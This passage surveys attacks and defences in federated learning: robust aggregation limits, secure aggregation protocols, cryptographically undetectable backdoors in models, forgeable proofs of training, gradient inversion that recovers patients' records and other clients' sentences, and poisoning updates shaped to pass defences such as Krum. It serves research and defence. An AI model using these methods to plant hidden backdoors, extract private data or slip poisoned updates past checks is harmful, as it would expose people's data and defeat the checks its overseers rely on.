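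The trimmed mean achieves this order of error when the error function is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The median's error has an extra term of order $1/m$, but the server can use it without knowing how many clients are bad.

These theorems guarantee little for large neural networks, whose error functions are not bowl-shaped. For such functions, Yin and colleagues proved only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. Their theorem for the median also needs more than four clients per parameter in practice, or over 6.6 million clients for the network of 1,663,370 parameters mentioned earlier. The median may well work with far fewer, but this theorem does not prove it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) adds that, under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules can exceed the best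 possible by a factor of the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 1,290 for the same network.

| Rule | Bad clients tolerated | Main assumptions, besides identically distributed data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None | None |
| Median | Less than half, with a margin | Gradients with limited variance and skew; many more clients than parameters |
| Trimmed mean | Less than half | Very large gradients are rare; the server trims at least the bad share at each end |
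| Krum | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$ | Random error much smaller than the true gradient |

### When clients have different data

Hospitals treat different mixes of patients, so their updates differ even when every hospital is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that robust aggregation rules can then fail with no attacker present. If six clients send −1 and five send +1, the average is about −0.09, but the median and Krum both return −1, leaving almost half of the clients with no influence on the result. In their tests on digits divided unevenly among clients, the median's accuracy fell to 80%, against 99% for the plain average. Attackers can make this worse by copying one honest client's update, so that its data seem more common than they are. The server cannot filter out the copies without also rejecting the original.

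Suppose that two of ten hospitals may be malicious, and that eight send 0 and two send 10. If the two that sent 10 are the attackers, the average of the honest values is 0. But if those two are honest hospitals with unusual patients, and two of the others are attackers who copied their neighbours, the honest average is 20/8 = 2.5. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them.

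Karimireddy and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a theorem. Let $G^2$ be the largest average squared difference between one honest client's gradient and the average gradient of all honest clients. In the worst case, any method ends at a point where the squared length of the gradient is at least of the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. Neither longer training nor more data from the same clients helps, because the server still can't tell an unusual client from a malicious one.

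They also proposed a partial remedy called bucketing, in which the server averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule. The group averages are more alike than the original updates, but one bad update corrupts its whole group's average. With bucketing, Krum provably tolerates bad clients as long as they make up just under a quarter of the total, and the median tolerates just under half. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences between updates at all, and recommends averaging each update with its nearest neighbours instead.

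Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, argued that a fixed limit on the differences is unrealistic, since it fails even for simple regression. They let the average squared difference grow with the honest average gradient $g$, up to $G^2 + B^2\lVert g\rVert^2$. No method can then give a guarantee unless the bad share is below $1/(2+B^2)$, and the remaining error is at least proportional to

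$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

For ten hospitals and $B = 1$, the fraction in front of $G^2$ is 0.14 with one bad hospital, 0.5 with two and 3 with three. With four, the error has no upper limit. Allouah and colleagues also proved that a robust form of gradient descent matches this bound up to a constant.

The error can disappear if $G$ is zero, which happens when one model fits every client's data perfectly. As training approaches that model, all honest gradients shrink to zero, so an attacker's update stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the true optimum in this case if $B$ and the share of attackers are small enough, and they consider a perfect fit realistic for large neural networks. A perfect fit is impossible, though, if two hospitals would label the same patient differently.

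### Combining robust and secure aggregation

All these rules require the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the five-client example, the server would learn only the total, 54.2, and could not remove the 50. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes this conflict and proposes a protocol called BREA to resolve it. Each client splits its update into secret shares and gives one to every other client. The clients use the shares to calculate the distances between updates without seeing the updates themselves. The server reconstructs only these distances, uses them to choose updates as Krum does, and then learns the sum of the chosen updates.

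BREA needs many honest clients. To withstand $A$ attackers, $D$ dropouts and $T$ clients that share what they see with the server, it needs at least $2A + 1 + D + 2T$ clients. With 40 clients, 12 of them attackers, it can tolerate five dropouts and five colluding clients. The server also learns from the distances which clients have similar updates, which hints at whose data are similar. The proof of convergence assumes identically distributed data. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) removes that assumption by privately mixing each update with its nearest neighbours, but its communication grows with the square of the number of clients.

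Other designs use several servers. In *PRoVeFL* (2026), by Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, clients encrypt their updates and multiply them all by the same secret random number. If that number were 7, updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 would become 6.3, 7.0, 7.7, 8.4 and 350. The servers can decrypt these results and see which to drop without learning the original values, although the ratios between them remain visible. The scheme protects privacy if at least one server is honest. In *RoFL* (2021), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues caution that it is hard in practice to arrange servers that can be trusted not to collude.

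Touat, Sabater and colleagues' *Giskard* (2026) needs no central server. It finds an approximate median by counting, which is much easier to do securely than sorting. For five values with a median of 1.1, small committees of participants first count how many values are at most 2, and get four. They then count how many are at most 1, and get two, so the median must lie between 1 and 2. They keep halving the range until they get close to 1.1. The committees add noise to each count for differential privacy, and an attacker can change each count by only one. The protocol is secure if fewer than a quarter of the participants are malicious, and Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants.

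Limiting the size of each update takes less computation. RoFL does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each client proves that its hidden update is within the limit, and the server then adds up the updates as usual. A limit of 2 would block the 50, but the attacker could still send −2 and pull the average down to 0.44. Lycklama and colleagues found such limits much less effective against backdoors aimed at rare inputs. *EIFFeL* (2021) lets the server enforce other checks in a similar way.

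According to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), it is still unclear whether the median, trimmed mean and Krum are compatible with existing secure aggregation. This is consistent with the proposals above, because standard secure aggregation only computes sums, and BREA, PRoVeFL and Giskard replace it with protocols that are heavier or need stronger assumptions about who is honest.

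Differential privacy adds a further cost. If clients add the noise themselves, honest updates become more varied and attackers have more room to hide. Even a trusted server that sees every update faces a limit, which Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*. If the guarantee protects whole clients and ε is below 1, the squared gradient at the end of training is, in the worst case, at least of the order of

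$$\frac{f}{n}G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. The first term is the price of heterogeneous data, and the second is the price of privacy. The second term shrinks with the square of the number of honest clients, so here too ten hospitals fare far worse than thousands of phones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

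A hospital that hands all its training to one provider has no other updates to compare, so it can only test the model it gets back. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest provider can plant a backdoor that such tests will miss. Without the provider's secret key, no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly. With the key, the provider can alter any input very slightly to make the model give any answer the provider chooses.

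Goldwasser and colleagues' simplest construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The provider adds a check to the model so that if the least important digits of a patient's record contain a valid signature of the rest of the record, the model gives the answer the provider chose. Otherwise it behaves normally. Without the key, finding a record that triggers the backdoor would mean forging a signature, so even someone who has seen triggered records can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make this backdoor survive further training by the customer. But the guarantee covers only testers who query the model, because someone who examined its parameters might notice the signature check.

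Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that picks many random wave-like functions of the input and learns how much weight to give each. The provider runs the method correctly on the right data but draws the functions from a secretly skewed distribution. Detecting the skew would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data (sparse PCA). Both kinds of model are far simpler than modern deep networks. They leave open whether other popular training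 methods allow such backdoors.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a customer may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct score is twice the input, but the provider has rigged the model to answer 0 instead of 14 when the input is 7. The customer can split 7 at random into two numbers, such as 3 and 4, get the answers 6 and 8, and add them to get 14. The provider cannot predict the split, so rigging a few chosen inputs no longer helps. To correct for occasional wrong answers, the customer can repeat this with other splits and combine the results.

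This defence works only if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and yes-or-no answers that depend mostly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. The defence's only assumptions about the model are ones the customer can check, such as its average accuracy. But a hospital cannot easily know whether readmission risk is close to linear, and if it is, the hospital might be able to train a model itself.

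### Proofs of training

Instead of testing the finished model, the hospital could check how the provider trained it. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The provider keeps a log of intermediate versions of the model, the examples used at each stage and the training settings. A checker starts from a logged version $w_i$, repeats the training step $g$ on the logged examples $x_i$, and compares the result with the next version. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) summarises the definition, a log is valid if

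$$\text{distance}\big(w_{i+1},\, g(w_i, x_i)\big) \le \tau$$

at every step. The tolerance $\tau$ is necessary because the same training step can give slightly different results on different hardware. A valid log is evidence that the provider did the training, but not a mathematical proof.

A forger could also exploit the tolerance. Someone with a stolen model could invent a series of versions leading up to it, each within $\tau$ of the last, and log a step size so small that real training would hardly change the model. Every step would then pass the check. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) demonstrated practical forgeries of this kind. A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor could use the same tolerance by altering the model slightly at each step.

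Cryptographic proofs of training leave no such gap. The provider commits to the data, which fixes them without revealing them, and then gives a zero-knowledge proof that a stated algorithm, run on those data, produces the model. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early work covered only simple models such as decision trees, and until very recently researchers considered such proofs impractical for large neural networks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it is long, often random, and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a proof system for large language models. Some schemes reduce the computation by checking only a random sample of steps. Checking one step in ten would miss a single altered step 90% of the time.

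A complete proof of training must also cover how the random numbers were drawn. The provider who backdoors random Fourier features follows the algorithm exactly and cheats only in drawing the random numbers, so a proof that allows any random numbers would not rule out the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

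A proof of training also can't show that the data were sound. If someone adds fifty false records to the hospital's files, an honest provider will train a poisoned model and can prove that it did every step correctly. The hospital has to check the records separately. It is more exposed if it also relies on the provider's expertise, because a provider that chooses the data and the algorithm can choose bad ones and still prove that it carried out the training correctly.

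## Experiments that rebuild training data from shared updates

In plain federated averaging, the server receives each client's update without masks, noise or encryption. None of the privacy proofs above applies, so researchers have used gradient inversion attacks to measure how much these updates leak. Such attacks can prove that the tested setup leaks, but not that it is private.

### Dividing one gradient by another

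The simplest attack is a division. In a linear layer, a basic building block of neural networks, each neuron multiplies the input $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$ to get $z = w \cdot x + b$. Let $u$ be the error signal, the rate at which the model's error changes with $z$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = u\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = u$$

The update contains both gradients, so anyone who holds it can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the input. If a patient's record is (2, 4) and the error signal is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1, 2) and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing (1, 2) by 0.5 gives the patient's record, (2, 4).

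A batch of several records blurs this, because their gradients add up. Suppose a second patient's record is (6, 2), with an error signal of 1.5. It contributes (9, 3) to the weight gradient and 1.5 to the bias gradient. The totals are (10, 5) and 2, and the division gives (5, 2.5), which is neither patient's record. In general the result is a weighted mean,

$$\frac{\sum_k u_k x_k}{\sum_k u_k}$$

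in which the first patient here counts for a quarter and the second for three quarters. (If some error signals are negative, the result can even lie outside the range of the records.)

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the division is exact again if only one record in the batch activates a neuron, because the other records then contribute nothing to that neuron's gradient. The layer also has to be the first in the network, because in a later layer the division recovers only the earlier layers' output for that record. Many image networks start with convolutions, which slide small filters across the picture, so attackers need another method for them.

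### Searching for data that match the update

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced the division with a search. The attacker starts from a random image $x$ and a random label $y$, calculates the gradient they would produce on the current model, and compares it with the client's gradient $g$. The attacker then adjusts $x$ and $y$ slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this thousands of times. The aim is to find

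$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\ \lVert \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

Zhu and colleagues recovered images pixel by pixel and texts word by word from gradients, which many people then thought were safe to share. But their public code attacked a small, simple network, and *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) put the limit of accurate recovery at eight images per batch.

The search often settled on the wrong label, but *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient. In a typical classifier, the error signal for each class is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 for the correct class, so only the correct class has a negative signal. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the first is correct, the error signals are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1.

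Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, changed how the search compares gradients. Their version compares only the directions of the two gradients, ignoring their lengths, and favours smooth pictures:

$$\arg\min_{x}\ 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to smoothness. Geiping and colleagues rebuilt high-resolution images from trained deep networks. They also concluded that averaging gradients over several images or training steps does not protect users. Later experiments only partly support this conclusion.

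### Servers that follow the protocol

An honest-but-curious server has the model and sees every client's update, so it can run this search on each one. Guo, Wang and colleagues ran the attack by Geiping and colleagues on sets of 64 images, mostly with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. They scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for an exact copy and close to 0 for an unrelated image.

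Reconstructions were worse with larger batches, higher resolution, deeper networks and models that had already been trained. A single image was harder to recover from a 50-layer network than 64 images from the 18-layer one. Reconstructions of four small photographs scored 0.74 when the labels were different but 0.41 when they were the same, because the gradients of photographs with the same label were too similar to tell apart.

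Some attacks search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. The results look convincing but may reflect little of the client's data. When Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise in one such attack, it still produced plausible pictures as long as it had the right label.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested newer networks under conditions that favour the attacker. Each update came from one image and one training step, the attacker knew the label, and the researchers chose images that seemed easy to recover. At a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T, leaked recognisable structure. When the update came from two images, Swin-T's score fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and the reconstructed picture was almost pure noise.

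These scores are a rough guide at best. One reconstruction scored 0.34 although no object was visible in it, while smaller pictures from another network still had recognisable content at 0.05. Valadi and colleagues therefore also judged the results by eye.

Normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, seems to be part of the explanation. During training, many networks rescale these numbers using the average and spread of the current batch, so the gradient depends in a complicated way on the data the attacker wants. When clients instead used stored averages, as a finished model does, Valadi and colleagues could rebuild images from a version of ResNet-18 that had otherwise resisted the attack. They also recovered faint shapes from one of the three object detectors they tested, YOLOv8-nano, though all three resisted when clients trained normally.

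They also checked whether the search had failed only because it was badly tuned. At points along a path from random noise to the true image, they compared a step towards the image with the best of ten random steps of the same size. For the detectors in normal training, the best random step improved the match more 88% to 97% of the time, so a search starting from noise had almost no guidance towards the image. At 224 × 224 pixels, however, this check could not distinguish vulnerable networks from resistant ones.

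Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack is improbable against modern image systems. But they used one target image per setting and gave the attacker no learned knowledge of what the client's images look like. They also warn that the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they attacked successfully. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in the answer.

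The paper describes a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that gradient inversion might expose patients' data through the providers' local models, and the pilot did not get an extension. The pilot used tables of patient data, so experiments on photographs cannot show whether the authority was too cautious. A model for such tables often starts with a linear layer, and after a single training step the division above would recover any record that was the only one to activate a neuron.

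### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can isolate individual training records within a shared update. In an attack called Robbing the Fed, the server adds a linear layer to the front of the network, and each neuron in that layer responds only to pictures above a certain brightness.

The two patient records can illustrate this, with their totals, 6 and 8, standing in for brightness. The first neuron responds to totals above 5 and the second to totals above 7. The first neuron's gradients combine both records, giving (10, 5) and 2. The second neuron's gradients come from the second record alone, giving (9, 3) and 1.5. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (1, 2) and 0.5, and dividing (1, 2) by 0.5 returns the first record, (2, 4). For the subtraction to work, the server has to set up the next layer so that each record has the same error signal at both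 neurons.

Guo, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 such thresholds and recovered 60 to 64 of 64 images at every batch size they tried, from 1 to 64, for both small and large photographs. Another attack, Fishing, changes only the model's existing parameters. The server lowers the model's confidence in one class so images of that class dominate the gradient. The server still has to search for the image, but a larger batch no longer protects the client.

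Guo and colleagues consider both attacks impractical because clients can easily detect them. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it themselves. A hospital's engineers could compare the model they receive with the agreed design and would probably notice an extra layer. Changed values among millions of parameters are harder to spot, and a phone usually runs whatever software the server's operator supplies.

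### A client that recovers other clients' sentences

A client sees less than either kind of server. It gets the shared model before and after each round, but no individual update except its own. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) showed that this can be enough to recover other clients' text word for word. In their tests the attacker follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives, although they call it malicious in places.

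Suppose $c$ clients each send one gradient, and the server averages them and changes the model by $\eta$ times the average. The attacker divides the change in the model by $\eta$ to get the average gradient $G$. It then removes its own gradient, $g_a$:

$$R = \frac{c\,G - g_a}{c-1}$$

$R$ is the average gradient of the other clients. The attacker has to know $\eta$ and the number of clients in the round to calculate it. With only two clients, $R$ is the other client's gradient.

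The attack on $R$ repeats four steps:

1. List the words. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In some models only the rows of tokens in the clients' text have a gradient. In one test this revealed 866 of 921 tokens, with no false ones.
2. Build candidate sentences from that list, one token at a time, keeping the most promising at each length. The score combines the model's own probability for the next token with evidence from the gradient, since each token's row in the output layer records the contexts that came before it.
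3. Check each candidate. The attacker calculates the gradient the sentence would have produced and tests whether $R$ contains it in the same proportion at three or more of its tokens, including one near the end.
4. Subtract the gradients of the confirmed sentences and start again with what is left.

In the main test, four clients trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on 32 film-review sentences each, with up to 16 tokens per sentence. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, or 78%, with no false sentences. The attack also recovered names and telephone numbers from a collection of company emails.

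The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from updates with up to four times more tokens than the model's hidden dimension. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. It is 768 in Pythia-160M, and it limited DAGER, the strongest earlier attack. DAGER accepts a token if its numbers are a combination of the directions present in the gradient. Once an update contains about 768 tokens, the gradient can cover every direction, and DAGER then accepts every token.

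The new attack also recovers less from larger updates and longer texts. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 41% to 43% of 512 eight-token sentences, and recovery approached zero for the largest updates, which held up to 65,536 tokens. They recovered all 32 emails in another test at lengths of up to 48 tokens, but at 96 tokens recovery dropped sharply and a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong.

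The full method also depends on how a model arranges its layers. It works on Pythia and GPT-J, where part of the first layer's calculation depends only on the current token, so the attacker can repeat that calculation for each token on the list. GPT-2 is built differently, and a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences from it across all the tests, 38 of them correct. The same version recovered 7 of 32 sentences from the larger Mistral-7B.

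The danger is therefore greatest when a few organisations fine-tune a language model together and share it after small batches. A round with thousands of phones would usually contain far more text than the attack can separate. Shrikanth and colleagues did not test a client that breaks the protocol, for example by sending false updates that make other clients' data easier to recover.

### Why text leaked and photographs did not

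A search can improve a picture little by little, but it can't do the same with text, because there is no word halfway between "heart" and "lung". Researchers used to think this made text the harder target. Shrikanth and colleagues benefit from it, because a guessed sentence is either right or wrong and they can check it against the gradient. Many slightly different photographs produce nearly the same gradient, so a search can match the update well and still end on the wrong picture. An attacker who has confirmed a sentence can also subtract its exact contribution, whereas subtracting an approximate photograph would leave errors that spoil the next step.

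The attacker also starts with more information about text than about images. The gradient can reveal which words were used, but it contains no similar list of the pixels in a photograph. The attacker can use the model under attack to judge which sentences are plausible. Without that guidance, the number of sentences recovered in the main test fell from 100 to 48. Text also has fewer unknowns. A sentence of 16 tokens is 16 choices from a known list, while a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers.

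The two results do not fairly compare text and images, because Valadi and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers with learned knowledge of what pictures look like, and a language model provides roughly that kind of knowledge for text. They mention GradViT, an earlier attack that gets this knowledge from a second network and has rebuilt images of 224 × 224 pixels. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also note that an attacker who suspects that a record comes from a known dataset can calculate the gradient of every record in that dataset and see which one matches.

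### What the defences achieved and what they cost

In these experiments, larger batches protected photographs well and text less well, and gave no protection against the server that added a layer. None of the experiments measured how larger batches affect the model's accuracy.

Secure aggregation has a similar effect on an honest-but-curious server, because the sum of the updates looks like one very large batch. The sum is exact apart from rounding, so the model is as accurate as it would be without secure aggregation. But the client in Shrikanth and colleagues' attack needs only the sum, so secure aggregation alone should not stop it, although they did not test this. A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation. In Guo, Wang and colleagues' LOKI attack, the server sends each client different filters so that it can separate their gradients within the sum.

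Taking several training steps before each update should also help, because the server then sees only the combined result. Guo and colleagues tested this with one to five passes through the data. When the server treated the update as a single gradient, SSIM was between 0.13 and 0.23. When it knew the clients' settings and imitated their training, SSIM rose to between 0.30 and 0.53, and more passes did not clearly lower it. They conclude that federated averaging resists the attack, but the higher scores are often more realistic because the server's operator usually chooses the clients' settings. Shrikanth and colleagues found that text recovery did not change across 20 combinations of training steps and step sizes.

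Clipping had no effect on the text attack either, which could still recover 100 of the 128 sentences. Clipping a whole gradient changes its length but not its direction, and Geiping and colleagues' search does not depend on length. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can estimate the clipping limit from the gradients it receives.

Pruning, a form of compression, sends only the largest entries of a gradient and sets the rest to zero. Zhu and colleagues called it the most effective defence in 2019 among those that leave the training setup unchanged. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, compared it with random noise and with their own defence, NODE, which adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. The last two columns for each dataset show SSIM under Geiping and colleagues' attack and under CI-Net, a newer attack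 that trains an image generator to match the gradient:

| Defence | Small photographs: accuracy | Geiping attack | CI-Net | Chest X-rays: accuracy | Geiping attack | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Pruning (90% on the photographs) | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 | 86.1% | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 85.2% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
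| Noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 85.0% | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| NODE, weaker setting | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 89.8% | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Pruning stopped the older attack and lowered accuracy on the photographs by 1.5 percentage points, but CI-Net still produced close copies. The weaker noise lowered accuracy by 4 points and barely hindered either attack. The stronger noise worked against both and lowered accuracy by about 6 points. These tests make attacks look easier than they usually are, because Ren and Zhang used networks with sigmoid activations. Guo, Wang and colleagues found that CI-Net fails without sigmoid activations, which are rare in current models.

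Even the smallest amount of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried against the text attack reduced exact recovery to zero, but they did not report how the noise affected the model's accuracy. Recovery also fell to zero when the server used FedAdam, an update rule that in the first round keeps little more than the sign of each entry in the average gradient. The researchers warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

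Noise with a formal differential privacy guarantee can reduce accuracy much more. In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 clients whose data differed, using three differentially private methods at ε = 4. On small photographs, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 29.1% with the worst method and 52.2% with the best, while SSIM under Geiping and colleagues' attack fell from 0.64 to about 0.27. On handwritten characters, accuracy with the best method fell only from 72.8% to 71.2%, and SSIM fell from 0.89 to 0.19.

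That paper also promotes an alternative in which each client keeps part of its model private and shares only a second network, which generates the rest. An earlier version of this design reached 72.0% on the photographs, slightly better than ordinary federated averaging, and its SSIM was as low as with differential privacy. Its updates were about 65 times larger, a problem the new version tries to fix by compressing them. Like NODE, the design did well against existing attacks, but it has not yet been tested against attackers who have adapted to it, as they did to clipping and pruning.

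## Experiments that poison training

A client in federated learning can spy on other clients, and it can also damage the shared model by poisoning its data or its update. Attackers mostly poison updates to do general damage and poison data to plant backdoors.

Some backdoor attacks poison both the training data and the model update. In model replacement, the attacker trains on backdoored examples and then multiplies the update by roughly the number of clients in the round. With ten equally weighted clients, the server's averaging divides the update by ten, so the backdoor reaches the global model at full strength. Neurotoxin also combines the two. It changes only the parameters that honest clients rarely change, which makes later rounds less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

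### Shaping an update to pass a known rule

In the crudest attacks on updates, attackers send random noise or an honest update with every sign reversed. The median or Krum can exclude these updates if they lie far from the others, so more careful attackers keep their updates close to the honest ones while pushing the model in a harmful direction. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several attacks in which the attacker starts from the server's checks and designs updates to pass them.

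A Little Is Enough exploits aggregation rules that follow the majority. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest clients' values, and all send μ − zσ. They choose the largest z that still leaves enough honest clients below that value to form a majority with them. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. To reach a majority of 26, they need two of the 26 honest clients, or 7.7%, below them. In a normal distribution, 7.7% of values lie more than about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers set z to 1.4. The median is then the value they sent. With only ten attackers, they need 16 of the 40 honest clients below them, and z falls to 0.25.

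The MinMax attack passes checks based on distance. The attacker moves its update as far as possible from the honest average while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. This achieves little with a single parameter. If the honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the attacker can go no lower than 0.9. The attacker gains more room in a network with many parameters. If honest values scatter independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, two honest updates are typically $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. An attacker who shifts every parameter by a full $\sigma$ from the average is typically the same distance from each honest update.

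In the Fang attack, the malicious clients run their own copy of the server's rule. Against Krum, they estimate which way training would move each parameter, build an update that goes the other way, and check whether Krum would pick it. If not, they try a smaller or larger step, and if that fails, they add more crafted updates to support the first. This search made a training round on handwritten digits take 97 times as long as a normal one.

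These attacks also require a well-informed attacker. A Little Is Enough and MinMax start from the honest clients' updates, which other clients normally cannot see, and an attacker using the Fang attack must know or guess the server's rule.

### Seventeen defences against fifteen attacks

Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks, eight on updates and seven on data, against 17 defences. They trained a small network on the MNIST digits and ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The clients held either similar data or uneven data, with some classes much more common for some clients than for others. Every client took part in every round. In half the tests, clients sent one gradient per round, and in the other half they first trained for several passes, as in federated averaging. This made 2,040 combinations.

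Three of the defences that did well are new here. With FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to clients' updates that point the same way. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops those furthest out along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, drops the odd ones, clips the rest and adds noise. (Multi-Krum, also in the table, averages several of the updates with the best Krum scores.)

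The table gives averages over all settings. The accuracy columns cover the attacks on updates. The last two columns cover the attacks on data and show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, so lower is better there.

| Defence | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Attacker's success, digits | Attacker's success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
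| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

With no attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on the digits and 71.2% on the photographs. FLTrust and DnC therefore held up well against general damage, but FLTrust needs clean data that resemble the clients' own. A server operator who could easily collect such data would have less reason to use federated learning.

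Six of the 17 defences did worse than the plain average on the digits, including Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Bucketing, which has a proof for uneven data, did worst. The ranking was quite different against poisoned data. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped most attacks on the photographs, while FLTrust, the best defence on the digits, failed to stop nearly half of them.

Uneven data weakened almost every defence. When clients sent one gradient per round on the digits, FLAME's accuracy against attacks on updates fell from 94.4% with similar data to 55.0% with uneven data. The median fell from 91.9% to 52.3%, DnC from 95.1% to 66.1% and FLTrust from 95.4% to 88.3%. This fits the theorems, in which unusual honest clients make attackers harder to detect. Accuracy also depended on the training method. With similar data, the accuracy of SignGuard, a defence that compares the signs of the updates,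 rose from 72.2% to 95.5% when clients trained for several passes before sending an update.

In a further test on the digits, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 out of 50. Accuracy under attacks on updates fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Against poisoned data, FLTrust and DnC worsened fastest, and FLAME did best. Based on these results, a hospital network's choice of defence would depend on which kind of attack it fears more.

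Simple attacks were often the most harmful. On the photographs, random noise cut average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, while A Little Is Enough cut it only to 70.1%. On the digits, A Little Is Enough did more harm than noise. Zhang and colleagues blame the formula for z, which gave values too small for the photographs. A real attacker would probably have tuned z by hand, so the small drop is weak evidence that the attack is harmless on photographs. The averages in the table can also understate the danger, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

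### When the server picks clients at random

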